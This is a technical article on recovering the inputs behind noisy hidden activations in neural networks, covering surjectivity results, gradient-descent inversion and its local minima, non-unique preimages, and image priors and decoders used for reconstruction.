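A function is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it, so its reachable set is the whole output space. A ReLU layer can't be surjective because its outputs are never negative. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, therefore added a linear output layer. They found that a network with one hidden layer and a single output is surjective exactly when, with its biases set to zero, it can produce both a positive and a negative value. Deciding whether it can is NP-complete, even in this simple case.

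Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, often have a feature that guarantees surjectivity. They normalise the input to a block, apply the block, and add the original input to the result:

g(x) = x + F(LN(x))

F is the block's own computation and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. This arrangement is called Pre-LayerNorm. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that g is surjective for every continuous F, provided x can be any list of real numbers.

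This is because normalised inputs are bounded, so the size of F(LN(x)) never exceeds some limit M. If x is a single number, g(x) is x plus a continuous term between −M and M. As x goes from very negative to very positive, so does g(x), and since g is continuous, it takes every value in between. For longer lists, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. Given a target y, the map x ↦ y − F(LN(x)) sends a ball of radius |y| + M + 1 into itself. Any fixed point of this map satisfies x = y − F(LN(x)), so g(x) = y.

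A chain of surjective blocks is also surjective, so this result covers whole stacks of transformer blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab also examined blocks without this arrangement. They call a type of block "almost always" surjective if, for all weights except a set of zero volume, it can produce all outputs except a set of zero volume.

| Building block | Surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous block with Pre-LayerNorm | Always | The input passes through with only a bounded change |
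| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always | Its output grows without limit in every direction for nearly all weights |
| Standard (softmax) attention alone | No guarantee | For some weights, a bounded first output forces the second to be bounded |
| Two-layer ReLU or GeLU network alone | No guarantee | An output with only positive incoming weights has a lower limit |
| Block with normalisation at the end | Never | Normalisation confines all outputs to a bounded surface |

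GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A "no guarantee" entry means only that surjectivity fails for a set of weights with nonzero volume, however small. If an output has 1,000 incoming weights with random signs, the probability that all are positive is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof for two-layer networks therefore gives little evidence about whether a typical trained network is surjective.

Whether an input can reproduce the noisy activity depends on where in the transformer the noise is added. If it is added between Pre-LayerNorm blocks, some continuous input to the first block always reproduces the activity exactly, however strong the noise is. Inside a block, the hidden layer is often four times as wide as the block's input, so adding Gaussian noise there almost surely produces an activity that no input can reproduce.

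### Inputs that exist but are not usable

An input that exactly reproduces the noisy activity may be very unlike any input the network normally receives. For a Pre-LayerNorm block, y = x + F(LN(x)) implies that |x| is at least |y| − M, where M is an upper bound on |F(LN(x))|, so a very large target requires a large input. Jiang and Haghtalab note that some outputs may require very large or highly atypical inputs, particularly in directions where the network responds weakly.

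Real inputs also have limits. If the two-unit network accepts only values between 0 and 1, as it might for image pixels, its reachable set shrinks from a ray to the segment between (0, 0) and (1, 2). If x = 1 and rescaled dropout at p = 0.5 keeps both units, r is (2, 4). The input x = 2 would match r exactly but is outside the permitted range, so the best permitted input is the original, x = 1, with a residual of 5.

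In an image transformer, the first block's inputs are also constrained, because a linear map usually computes them from small patches of the image. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values. If the blocks use 1,024 numbers per patch, most of the inputs that the surjectivity proof allows do not correspond to any image, even one with unlimited pixel values. Text is even more restrictive, because prompts produce only a countable set of separate activities. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that an activity shifted by a typical steering vector almost surely matches none of them.

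## Running the descent and recognising a local minimum

A search can end with a positive error because no input produces the noisy activity r, or because it stopped at an input that was not the best one. If the target had no noise, the smallest possible error would be zero, so a positive error would mean the search had not found the best input. Noise usually makes the smallest possible error positive and unknown in advance, so it can be hard to tell from the final error whether the search got stuck.

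### The gradient and the algorithm

The search minimises the squared error

E(x\*) = |r − f(x\*)|² = Σᵢ (rᵢ − fᵢ(x\*))²

If one input value rises slightly, each term of the sum changes at a rate of −2(rᵢ − fᵢ(x\*)) times the derivative of fᵢ with respect to that input value. Those derivatives are the entries of the Jacobian J, so adding up over the units gives the gradient

∇E = −2Jᵀ(r − f(x\*))

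The update rule given earlier takes a step of size η against this gradient.

Software never has to build the whole matrix J. For a stack of L ReLU layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the chain rule gives

Jᵀe = W₁ᵀD₁ W₂ᵀD₂ ⋯ W_LᵀD_L e, with e = r − f(x\*)

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of its layer and a 0 for every silent one. From right to left, D_L sets the errors at silent units to zero, W_Lᵀ carries the remaining errors down one layer, and these two steps repeat for each layer down to the input. The error at a silent unit therefore never reaches the input, however large it is. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training.

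The whole procedure is:

1. Run the network once on x with the noise on, and save r.
2. Freeze the weights and switch the noise off.
3. Choose a starting input x\*.
4. Compute f(x\*), the error and the gradient, move x\* against the gradient, and repeat.
5. Stop when the gradient is close to zero, when the error has hardly changed for many steps, or when the steps run out.
6. Save x̂, f(x̂) and the residual, together with the start and the step size.

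Step 2 is easy to get wrong because deep-learning software usually has one switch for training and evaluation. If the network is left in training mode, dropout stays on and the search draws new noise at every step. With Gaussian dropout on the chosen layer, the search would on average minimise |r − f(x\*)|² + σ²|f(x\*)|², which favours small activities. In the two-unit network f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)), noise with σ = 1 would halve every positive matching input.

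The stopping rule in the University of Stuttgart manual was to end the search once it came within a preset distance of the target, which may never happen if the target is noisy. Lei and colleagues stopped when the length of the gradient fell to 10⁻⁹ or after a fixed number of steps. This works for noisy targets, although a zero gradient does not guarantee a good answer.

### Step size, momentum and curvature

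In the two-unit network with r = (1, 0), the gradient for positive candidates is 10(x\* − 0.2), so a step of size η multiplies x\* − 0.2, the candidate's signed distance from the best input, by 1 − 10η. A step size of 0.05 halves the distance, as in the earlier example. A step size of 0.15 multiplies it by −0.5. In a network without ReLUs, descent from x\* = 1 would then overshoot to −0.2, come back to 0.4 and still converge.

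| Step | x\* with η = 0.05 | Error | x\* with η = 0.15 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.81 | −0.2 | 1 |

With ReLUs, the search gets stuck at −0.2. Both units output zero there, so the gradient is exactly zero and the error stays at 1. The error is 1 for all negative inputs, and a flat region like this is called a plateau.

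The bad step cut the error from 4 to 1, so a rule that only rejects steps that raise the error would have accepted it. The careful search also has an error of 1 after two steps. The same step size of 0.15 works when the search starts at 0.5, because the candidate moves to 0.05, then to 0.275, and never drops below zero.

In larger networks, the right step size differs between directions. If the layer responds to small changes along some direction with strength s (a singular value of J), then near the answer each step multiplies the remaining distance along that direction by about 1 − 2ηs². The strongest direction limits the step size, so the search converges slowly along weak ones. If the strongest response is 100 times the weakest, a step size that corrects the strongest direction in one step needs about 7,000 steps to halve the distance along the weakest. A search of a few hundred steps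 makes almost no progress along such weak directions.

Momentum speeds this up by letting steps in the same direction accumulate:

v ← mv − η∇E, x\* ← x\* + v

Mahendran and Vedaldi used m = 0.9, which makes the steps up to ten times as long on a steady slope. They kept the step size fixed for a few hundred rounds and then cut it tenfold. But momentum can make an otherwise safe step size too large. In the two-unit network with η = 0.05, it carries the candidate from 1 to 0.6, 0.04 and −0.38, and then along the plateau to about −4.2.

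For each input value, Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Its first step has size η whether the gradient is 8 or 0.008, which helps on gentle slopes. Onoo and colleagues ran a variant called AdamW for 10,000 steps per inversion. For images, they adjusted the parameters of an untrained image-generating network instead of the pixels, and steadily lowered the step size to zero.

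Gauss-Newton steps also use the curvature of the error. They treat f as linear near the candidate and jump to the best input under that approximation:

x\* ← x\* + (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(r − f(x\*))

At x = 1 in the two-unit network, JᵀJ is 5 and Jᵀ(r − f(x\*)) is −4, so one step of −0.8 reaches 0.2. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, however, JᵀJ would have about 23 billion entries. JᵀJ also has no inverse if some change to the input leaves the activity unchanged. The Levenberg–Marquardt method makes the matrix invertible by adding a small positive number to its diagonal, which also shortens the steps.

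In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two image transformers that they had fine-tuned on MNIST digits. They started from random images, took up to 30 steps and then checked each result. The method found images that the networks classified as the chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9, although the images looked like random noise. The final check could separate success from failure because the targets were class probabilities, which the images could match closely. There is usually no such check for a noisy hidden activity. The method is also guaranteed to converge only from starts that are close enough to a solution.

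### Minima that the noise creates

A plateau is a failure of the path, because a shorter step would have avoided it. A local minimum is an input that has a lower error than all its neighbours but not the lowest error overall, and short steps lead straight into it. Noise can create one where none existed. Consider

f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

in which only one unit is active at a time, and the noisy activity r = (1, 2). For positive x\* the error is (1 − x\*)² + 4, which is smallest at x\* = 1, where it equals 4. For negative x\* it is 1 + (2 + x\*)², which is smallest at x\* = −2, where it equals 1. Between the two minima the error rises to 5 at x\* = 0. A search that starts at 0.5 moves up to 1 and stays there, although −2 is much better. Gauss-Newton reaches the same wrong answer in one step.

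Without noise, the target would be something like (1, 0), for which the error has only one minimum, at x\* = 1. Plain descent can still fail. Starting from −1, it approaches 0 slowly and stalls there with an error of 1, even though the error falls again just beyond 0. With momentum, using m = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the candidate crosses 0 on the fifth step and continues to 1.

Additive noise on this layer could produce (1, 2), but multiplicative noise could not, because for every input one of the units outputs zero. Dropout alone creates local minima in a slightly different network, f(x) = (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(1 − x)), where both units are active at x = 0. If dropout with drop probability p = 2/3 keeps both units, it rescales (1, 1) to (3, 3). The error then has minima of 9, 8 and 9 at x = −2, 0 and 2.

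A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Within each region of inputs that activates the same units, the error is bowl-shaped, and the bottom of the bowl is a local minimum if it lies inside the region. Noise moves the target and therefore the bottom of each bowl, so a region that had no local minimum can gain one.

The borders between regions are kinks, where the slope of the error changes suddenly. Some kinks are ridges, like the one at x\* = 0 above, but a minimum can also lie on a kink. Suppose f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x + 2)) and x = 1, so the activity is (1, 3), and Gaussian dropout changes it to (−1, 2.5). The best input is 0, but the slope is −1 just to the left of it and +1 just to the right. With a fixed step size, the candidate jumps back and forth across 0, so the gradient never approaches zero. Lowering the step size over time lets the candidate settle at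 0. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this, as did Onoo and colleagues.

Saturation can also stall a search. A sigmoid unit, which computes 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is almost flat for large inputs. At x = 10 its slope is about 0.00005. If the target is 0.5, the error is large, but a step size of 0.05 moves the candidate by only 0.000002. Adam would escape because it rescales small gradients. It cannot rescale a gradient of exactly zero, so none of these methods can move from a start where every ReLU unit outputs zero.

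### Where to start

An experimenter who added the noise knows the original input x, and starting the search there has advantages. Some units are active at x unless the layer was silent to begin with, the answer is nearby if the noise is weak, and the initial error, |r − f(x)|², is a baseline that the search should beat.

The starting point can also bias the result. Suppose x = 1 produces the activity (1, 0), and additive noise raises the second unit by 2, giving (1, 2). A search from x = 1 starts at the worse minimum and stays there. It returns x̂ = x, as if the noise had no effect, even though the best match is −2. In the dropout example with three minima, however, the original input is the best match, so starting elsewhere could only make the result worse.

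Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise because they want the image to contain only information from the activity and their preference for natural images. Starting from the original photograph would carry its details into the result. To measure how far noise moves an input, a sensible compromise is to run the search from x and from several other inputs, and keep the result with the lowest residual.

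Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal say they used gradient descent but do not describe the starting point or the step size. They inverted activities in networks with only one or two input values, where one can easily rule out local minima by computing the error on a fine grid of inputs and seeing where it is lowest.

### How often descent gets stuck

Much of the evidence comes from research on inverting image generators, where x is the short code and r is the image. To avoid local minima, Lei and colleagues inverted one layer at a time. Their linear program for a single ReLU layer cannot get stuck in a local minimum because the solutions form a convex set, meaning that any point between two solutions is also a solution.

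This stops being true with two layers. Their example is

G(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z₁ + 2z₂) − ReLU(3z₁ + z₂))

The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both give 1, but the input halfway between them, (0, 2), gives 2. The inputs that give 1 form two half-lines that meet at an angle at (−0.2, 0.6). This bend is not itself a local minimum, and descent could end anywhere along the half-lines, but no single linear program can describe them together.

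Inverting layer by layer still works if each layer's activity determines the activity of the layer below. Lei and colleagues proved that this holds with high probability for clean targets if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one below. About half the units are then active, so there are more equations than unknowns. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) later added an iterative method for inverting a single layer, using the biases of the inactive units in place of their missing values.

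For noisy targets, Lei and colleagues solved a series of linear programs and proved an upper bound on the error in the code. The proof assumes that many units have activity more than twice the largest error at any unit. Rescaled dropout at p = 0.5 never satisfies this assumption, because it either doubles an activity or sets it to zero, so the error at every active unit is as large as its activity.

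They also compared their method with gradient descent:

| Network (widths from code to image) | Target | Gradient descent | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20–100–500 | Noisy | Similar on average, with more outliers | Error grows roughly in line with the noise |
| Random, code–250–600 | Clean | Fails completely for codes of 60 numbers or more | Succeeds every time up to about 109 |
| Trained on MNIST, 20–60–784 | Noisy | Usually stuck in a local minimum | Usually close to the true code |

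Some of these failures may come from the settings. In the random networks, gradient descent had a step size of 1 and at most 1,000 steps. Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, allowed 10,000 steps and a choice of six step sizes. In their random networks, gradient descent recovered codes of 100 and 200 numbers if the hidden layer was wide enough. When that layer was much wider than the image, gradient descent succeeded where the layer-by-layer methods failed. They concluded that a code's length is a problem only relative to the width of the hidden layer.

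Their result for a trained generator is harder to dismiss. They inverted 512 clean images using gradient descent with 10,000 steps, momentum of 0.9 and a decaying step size, and it often failed completely. An exact match existed for every image, so the failures came from the search. Their layer-by-layer method did almost as well as one that was given the active units in advance.

This result shows that a reasonably careful search can get stuck in a local minimum of a trained network even without noise. It does not give a failure rate for dropout studies. The search through a generator adjusts a code of perhaps 20 numbers and has to start from a random code, whereas a study of dropout in a classifier adjusts hundreds of pixels and can start from the original image.

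Mathematical guarantees for gradient descent exist mainly for networks with random weights. In *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, Hand and Voroninski (2017) proved that, for suitable layer widths, the error has a downhill direction everywhere except near the solution and a negative multiple of it. A search can therefore compare the error at the input it has reached, x\*, with the error at −x\* and continue from the better one. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) extended the theory to an algorithm for noisy measurements.

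These early proofs needed each layer to be wider than the last by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the code's length. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) reduced this to a constant factor, and *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) allowed layers narrower than the one before. All of these proofs assume random weights, and training makes weights far from random, so none of them covers the networks people want to study.

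Work on other algorithms has gone further in some respects. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) analyses a search that adds random noise to every step, which can move it out of a shallow minimum. Its guarantee does not require Gaussian weights, but it relies on other assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. "Lifted" methods treat the activity of every layer as a separate unknown and adjust these unknowns in turn. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) reports a proof that one such method converges to the true input as the noise shrinks to zero, but a full theory for several layers is still missing. The proof also does not guarantee convergence to the true input under dropout noise, which does not shrink to zero.

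No fast method can work for every network unless P = NP, even if an approximate match is good enough. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, translated NP-complete graph problems into the question of whether any input brings the error below a given threshold.

### Telling a stuck search from a finished one

The clearest sign of a stuck search is a residual equal to |r|², the error of a candidate that silences the whole layer. The failed search in the two-unit network ended this way. Counting the active units at the final candidate confirms that the layer is silent. A residual no lower than the baseline |r − f(x)|² is also a warning, because the original input fits at least as well. If the noise is weak and equal on every unit, one can also compare the residual with its expected value of about (N − K)σ². A typical residual far above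 that value suggests a stuck search, although a single run can exceed it by chance.

The most useful test is to run the search without noise, using f(x) as the target, a starting point other than x, and the same step size and number of steps. Since x matches this target exactly, any remaining error comes from the search, provided the search includes no other penalty.

A penalty for unnatural images complicates this test. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made theirs a hundred times stronger, the average error for the first layer of a large classifier rose from 10% to 41% of the typical distance between two images' activities, even though the target had no noise. Onoo and colleagues inverted both noise-free and noisy activities, and their inversions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, were unstable and often returned an image of a single colour. Such results are weak evidence of how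 much noise the representation can tolerate.

A search that passes the trial can still fail on a noisy target, because noise can add minima that the clean target does not have. For example, in the network f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), a search from x = 0.5 finds the clean target (1, 0) but fails on the noisy target (1, 2).

Repeating the noisy search with a smaller step size shows whether the first run overshot. In the two-unit network, reducing the step from 0.15 to 0.05 changes the answer from −0.2 to 0.2 and lowers the residual from 1 to 0.8. Smaller steps do not help if the search has reached a true local minimum, in which case it needs new starting points. If a fifth of starts lead to the best minimum, ten independent starts miss it about 11% of the time and twenty about 1%.

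Restarts can take a long time. Onoo and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to invert one layer for one image at ten noise levels, so ten starts at each noise level would take over three hours. It may be more practical to restart only a random sample of the searches and report how often a new start lowers the residual.

Agreement between starts is good evidence but not proof, since they may all lead to the same poor minimum. Certifying that no distant input fits is hard in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie close together. The proof relies on outputs that no input can produce, and the difficulty for reachable outputs is still open. If different starts end at different inputs with the same low residual, the search may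 have worked and found more than one input that matches the activity.

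## When many inputs fit equally well

A layer with two inputs and a single unit shows how searches from different starts can end at different inputs with the same residual:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

If the noisy activity is r = 1, every input on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 matches it exactly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (2, −1). The unit responds only to the sum, so raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change its activity.

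The gradient is the same for both inputs, so descent moves them by equal amounts. The sum has to fall by 1 from (1, 1), so the search ends at (0.5, 0.5). It has to fall by 2 from (3, 0), so the search ends at (2, −1). The search never changes the difference between the two inputs, because the error does not depend on it.

If r = 0, every input in the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 fits. A search from (3, 0) approaches the edge of this region at (1.5, −1.5), while a search from (−4, 1) stays where it is.

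### Where the freedom comes from

When a layer has fewer units than inputs, the input can always change in some directions without affecting any unit. With 100 units and 784 pixels, there are at least 684 such independent directions. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* with a first layer of 100 ReLU units. They altered an image of a handwritten 3 until it looked like a 6, and then like a 4, while every unit in the layer kept exactly the same activity.

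Silent units add more freedom because a zero constrains the input less than a positive value does. Dropout increases this freedom by creating more zeros. In the earlier example of a first layer with 375 active units, at least 409 of the 784 pixel dimensions are free without noise. After dropout at p = 0.5, about 596 are free if an exact match exists.

Pooling discards information differently. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in a group, so if max(x₁, x₂) = 1, one input must be 1 and the other can be anything up to 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does not. Average pooling keeps the mean of a group but loses the arrangement of values within it.

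These losses accumulate with depth, because once a layer in a plain feedforward network gives two inputs the same activity, every later layer does too.

Noise can also create ambiguity by putting r equally close to two reachable activities. The layer f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) gives every input a different activity, but for r = (1, 1) the inputs 1 and −1 both leave a residual of 1.

### The start as a hidden prior

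In the one-unit layer, gradient descent ends at the fitting input closest to the start. A search that very weakly penalizes distance from the start would give the same answer, so choosing a start amounts to choosing a prior. This holds for plain gradient descent on any single ReLU layer as long as the same units stay active. In deeper networks it is only a rough guide, because the directions that don't affect the hidden activity change as the input changes.

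This can badly distort a measurement of noise. Suppose the original input is (1, 1), with activity 2, and a Gaussian multiplier of 0.5 reduces the activity to 1. A search that starts at the original input ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away from it. A search that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2, −1), which is 2.24 away from the original. Even without noise, the second search would end at (2.5, −0.5), 2.12 from the original, so nearly all of the 2.24 comes from the choice of starting point.

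Starting at the original input avoids this problem but hides the ambiguity. The answer (0.5, 0.5) looks like a modest change to the input and gives no sign that (101, −100) would have fitted just as well.

### When a ReLU layer has only one fitting input

Behrmann and colleagues worked out when a reachable activity of a single ReLU layer comes from only one input. They used the equalities and inequalities in Carlsson's description, where each active unit fixes its weighted sum and each silent unit only sets an upper limit on it.

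Let n be the number of inputs and A₊ the matrix of the active units' weights. If A₊ has rank n, the equalities determine the input completely and the preimage is one point. If its rank is lower, there are k = n − rank(A₊) independent directions to which no active unit responds, and the silent units determine how far the input can move along them:

- The preimage is bounded if every movement in these directions raises the weighted sum of at least one silent unit, because that unit eventually becomes active. Behrmann and colleagues call such a set of weights omnidirectional. It takes at least k + 1 silent units.
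- The preimage is unbounded if some movement raises none of these sums, because the input can then move that way forever.

Silent units can also reduce the preimage to one point, but only if at least k + 1 of their boundaries meet at that point. A layer with one input and two silent units can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on its weights and biases.

| Layer | Inputs that produce (0, 0) | Preimage |
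|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x), ReLU(2x) | x ≤ 0 | Unbounded |
| ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(−x − 1) | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Bounded |
| ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) | x = 0 | One point |

The last case is fragile, because lowering both constants by 0.01 turns the point into a short interval and raising both by 0.01 makes (0, 0) unreachable. Behrmann and colleagues therefore expect one-point preimages in practice only where enough units are active.

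They checked this on MNIST, using a first layer of 3,500 units so that about 784 would be active for a typical digit. With fewer than 723 active units, every preimage was unbounded. Between 723 and 784, only some were bounded. In the bounded cases, the active units determined the image so tightly that any changes still possible were invisible.

Calling a preimage "unbounded" assumes that pixels can take any value. If every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, all preimages are bounded, although they can still contain very different images. The conditions also apply to only one activity at a time. Later work studies whether a layer is one-to-one on a whole set of inputs. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) studies this for inputs inside a ball, and *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* derives how high the units' thresholds can be before the layer stops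 being one-to-one.

Even when only one input fits exactly, very different inputs can fit almost as well. Suppose a layer without ReLUs has one unit that computes x₁ + x₂ and another that computes 0.01(x₁ − x₂). For r = (1, 0), only (0.5, 0.5) fits exactly, but (2, −1) has a squared error of 0.0009, and many searches would stop there. Behrmann and colleagues make the same point about LeakyReLU, whose weak response to negative values makes its inverse unstable.

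### Penalties that favour image-like inputs

A search can also state its preferences openly. To invert image classifiers, Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties to the error. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale of the image, they minimised

|f(x\*) − r|² / |r|² + λ₁ Σ |x\*ᵢⱼ|⁶ + λ₂ Σ [(x\*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x\*ᵢⱼ)² + (x\*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x\*ᵢⱼ)²]

where x\*ᵢⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j, measured from the image's mean. The sixth power is small for ordinary pixel values and rises steeply for extreme ones, so it keeps the image within a normal range. The last term, a form of total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The standard version of total variation left isolated spikes in the images, and squaring the differences removed the spikes but also softened the edges.

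If the two inputs of the one-unit layer are neighbouring pixels, the penalty in the last term selects (0.5, 0.5) from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, wherever the search starts. The result is flat even if the original was a sharp edge such as (1, 0), because both inputs produce the same activity in the layer and only the penalty distinguishes them.

Penalties can also override what a layer does record. If the layer passes on both pixels unchanged, only one input matches the target (1, 0) exactly. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the search instead returns (2/3, 1/3), which has a third of that input's contrast.

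Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a close copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They used 100 photographs not used to train it and tried three strengths of the smoothness penalty, each ten times the previous one. The table gives the average error in the activity, as a percentage of the typical distance between two photographs' activities.

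| Layer | Error, weakest penalty | Error, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Second fully connected | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| Last (1,000 class scores) | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The images from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photographs but grew fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. When Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times on a photograph of a flamingo, the deepest layers gave several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes.

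The last layer had the lowest error, although its images were among the least like the originals. An image of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values, and the layer's 1,000 scores leave most of them undetermined. A low error therefore shows that the search matched the activity, but it is very little evidence that the search recovered the photograph.

The penalties are much of the reason these images were recognisable. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty much weaker, the activities still matched very accurately, but the images hardly resembled natural ones. They also chose the strength of this penalty for each layer partly by looking at the results, and made it a hundred times stronger for the deepest layers than for the first. The differences between their images from shallow and deep layers therefore reflect the change in penalty as well as the network.

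Newer networks show the same general trend. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that deeper layers keep the meaning of an image but lose its appearance and spatial detail, and it finds a similar pattern in pretrained vision transformers.

### An untrained network as a prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced the penalties with a second network that generates the image. They fed it a fixed array of random numbers, started it with random weights, and adjusted those weights until the generated image produced the target activity. They did not train the generator on any other images. Onoo and colleagues used this kind of generator in their image searches.

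The generator had about two million adjustable weights and could reproduce almost any image, even pure noise, given enough time. Ulyanov and colleagues found that it favoured natural images in that it fitted them much faster than random pixels. This is probably in part because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and so produces related patterns across the image. In a test on a heavily compressed picture, the result was clean after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the generator had also reproduced the compression artefacts. The number of steps is therefore part of the prior and should be reported with the method.

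For AlexNet, this approach gave much clearer images than total variation, especially from the fully connected layers, where many objects were still recognisable. Ulyanov and colleagues correctly argue that the images are free of bias from a training set. However, the generator's design still produces continuous surfaces and repeated textures, and clearer images do not prove that the layer encoded those details.

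### A trained decoder returns an average

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to predict an image directly from its activity. This decoder d minimises the average of |x − d(f(x))|² over many photographs. If several photographs share an activity, the single prediction with the smallest average squared error is their mean, so the ideal decoder returns

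d(r) = E[x | f(x) = r]

the average of all natural images that produce r, weighted by how common they are.

That average need not fit the activity. Suppose the only training inputs that produce 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. The decoder then returns (0.5, 0.5). This average fits if the layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), but if the layer computes max(x₁, x₂), the average produces 0.5 instead of 1. In images, averaging appears as blur, and Dosovitskiy and Brox use the amount of blur as a sign of how much information the layer discards.

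The decoder also fills in details it learned in training. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave a decoder the features of greyscale images, it often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, although the features contained no colour. It left some areas grey and sometimes produced the wrong colour.

With AlexNet, the decoder recovered colours and rough positions even from the last layer, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's images were sharper but had lost both. To check that the decoder was not guessing the colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed a red apple to green and to blue. The decoder reproduced each colour, so the last layer must contain information about colour. The results probably differ because colour affects the activity only slightly. A search that tolerates an error of 8.5% can get the colour wrong, whereas a decoder can learn to use small differences in activity.

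They also tested reconstruction from disturbed activities. Setting a random half of the values to zero damaged the reconstructions more than replacing all the positive values with one constant, even in AlexNet layers trained with dropout. In the first fully connected layer, nearly all the information about the image was in which units were active, and random zeroing corrupts that pattern. The decoder had learned only from undisturbed activities, so it could not distinguish the added zeros from real ones.

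If the decoder were trained on noisy activities, it would learn the average original input given r, including any correction for the noise. In the earlier two-unit network, it could learn to return the original input, 1, for the unrescaled activity (1, 0), instead of the matching input, 0.2.

One way to reduce blur is to reward the decoder for images that look real. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) did this and got sharper results from AlexNet. But in one example, the reconstructions from the deepest layers were pictures of dogs. The paper explains that any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies such a reward.

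*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. It produces a different image on each run, so it can show some of the variety that an average hides. The method was tested on 10,000 photographs and three classifiers, using either the last full grid of features or the average over all positions in the grid. The table gives the cosine similarity between the features of the generated and original images, and how often the classifier's top label for the original was among its top five for the generated image.

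| Classifier | Similarity, full grid | Similarity, average only | Label kept, full grid | Label kept, average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 87% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 94% | 42% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 95% | 47% |

Pooling therefore discards a lot of information the generator could have used. Even with the full grid, the similarities are far below 1, the value the original photograph would reach. The generated images are plausible and have related features, but they are not exact matches, so their variety does not measure the size of the preimage.

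### Inputs that people cannot recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues deliberately left out all such priors in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In the study of perception, a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks or sounds the same. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image or sound at some layer of a network.

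Each search started from faint random noise around mid-grey and ran for 24,000 steps, with the maximum step size halved every 3,000. For targets just after a ReLU, the search used a slope of 1 everywhere for that ReLU, because otherwise the errors at silent units could not guide it. A metamer was kept only if its activity matched the target better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of natural stimuli, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

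People then saw each of the resulting images for 400 photographs for 0.3 seconds and sorted them into 16 categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "airplane". Guessing would give 6.25% correct, and people had scored about 89% in an earlier laboratory test with similar photographs. For all ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many of the images looked like noise. Two speech networks gave a similar result when listeners had to identify one of 793 words.

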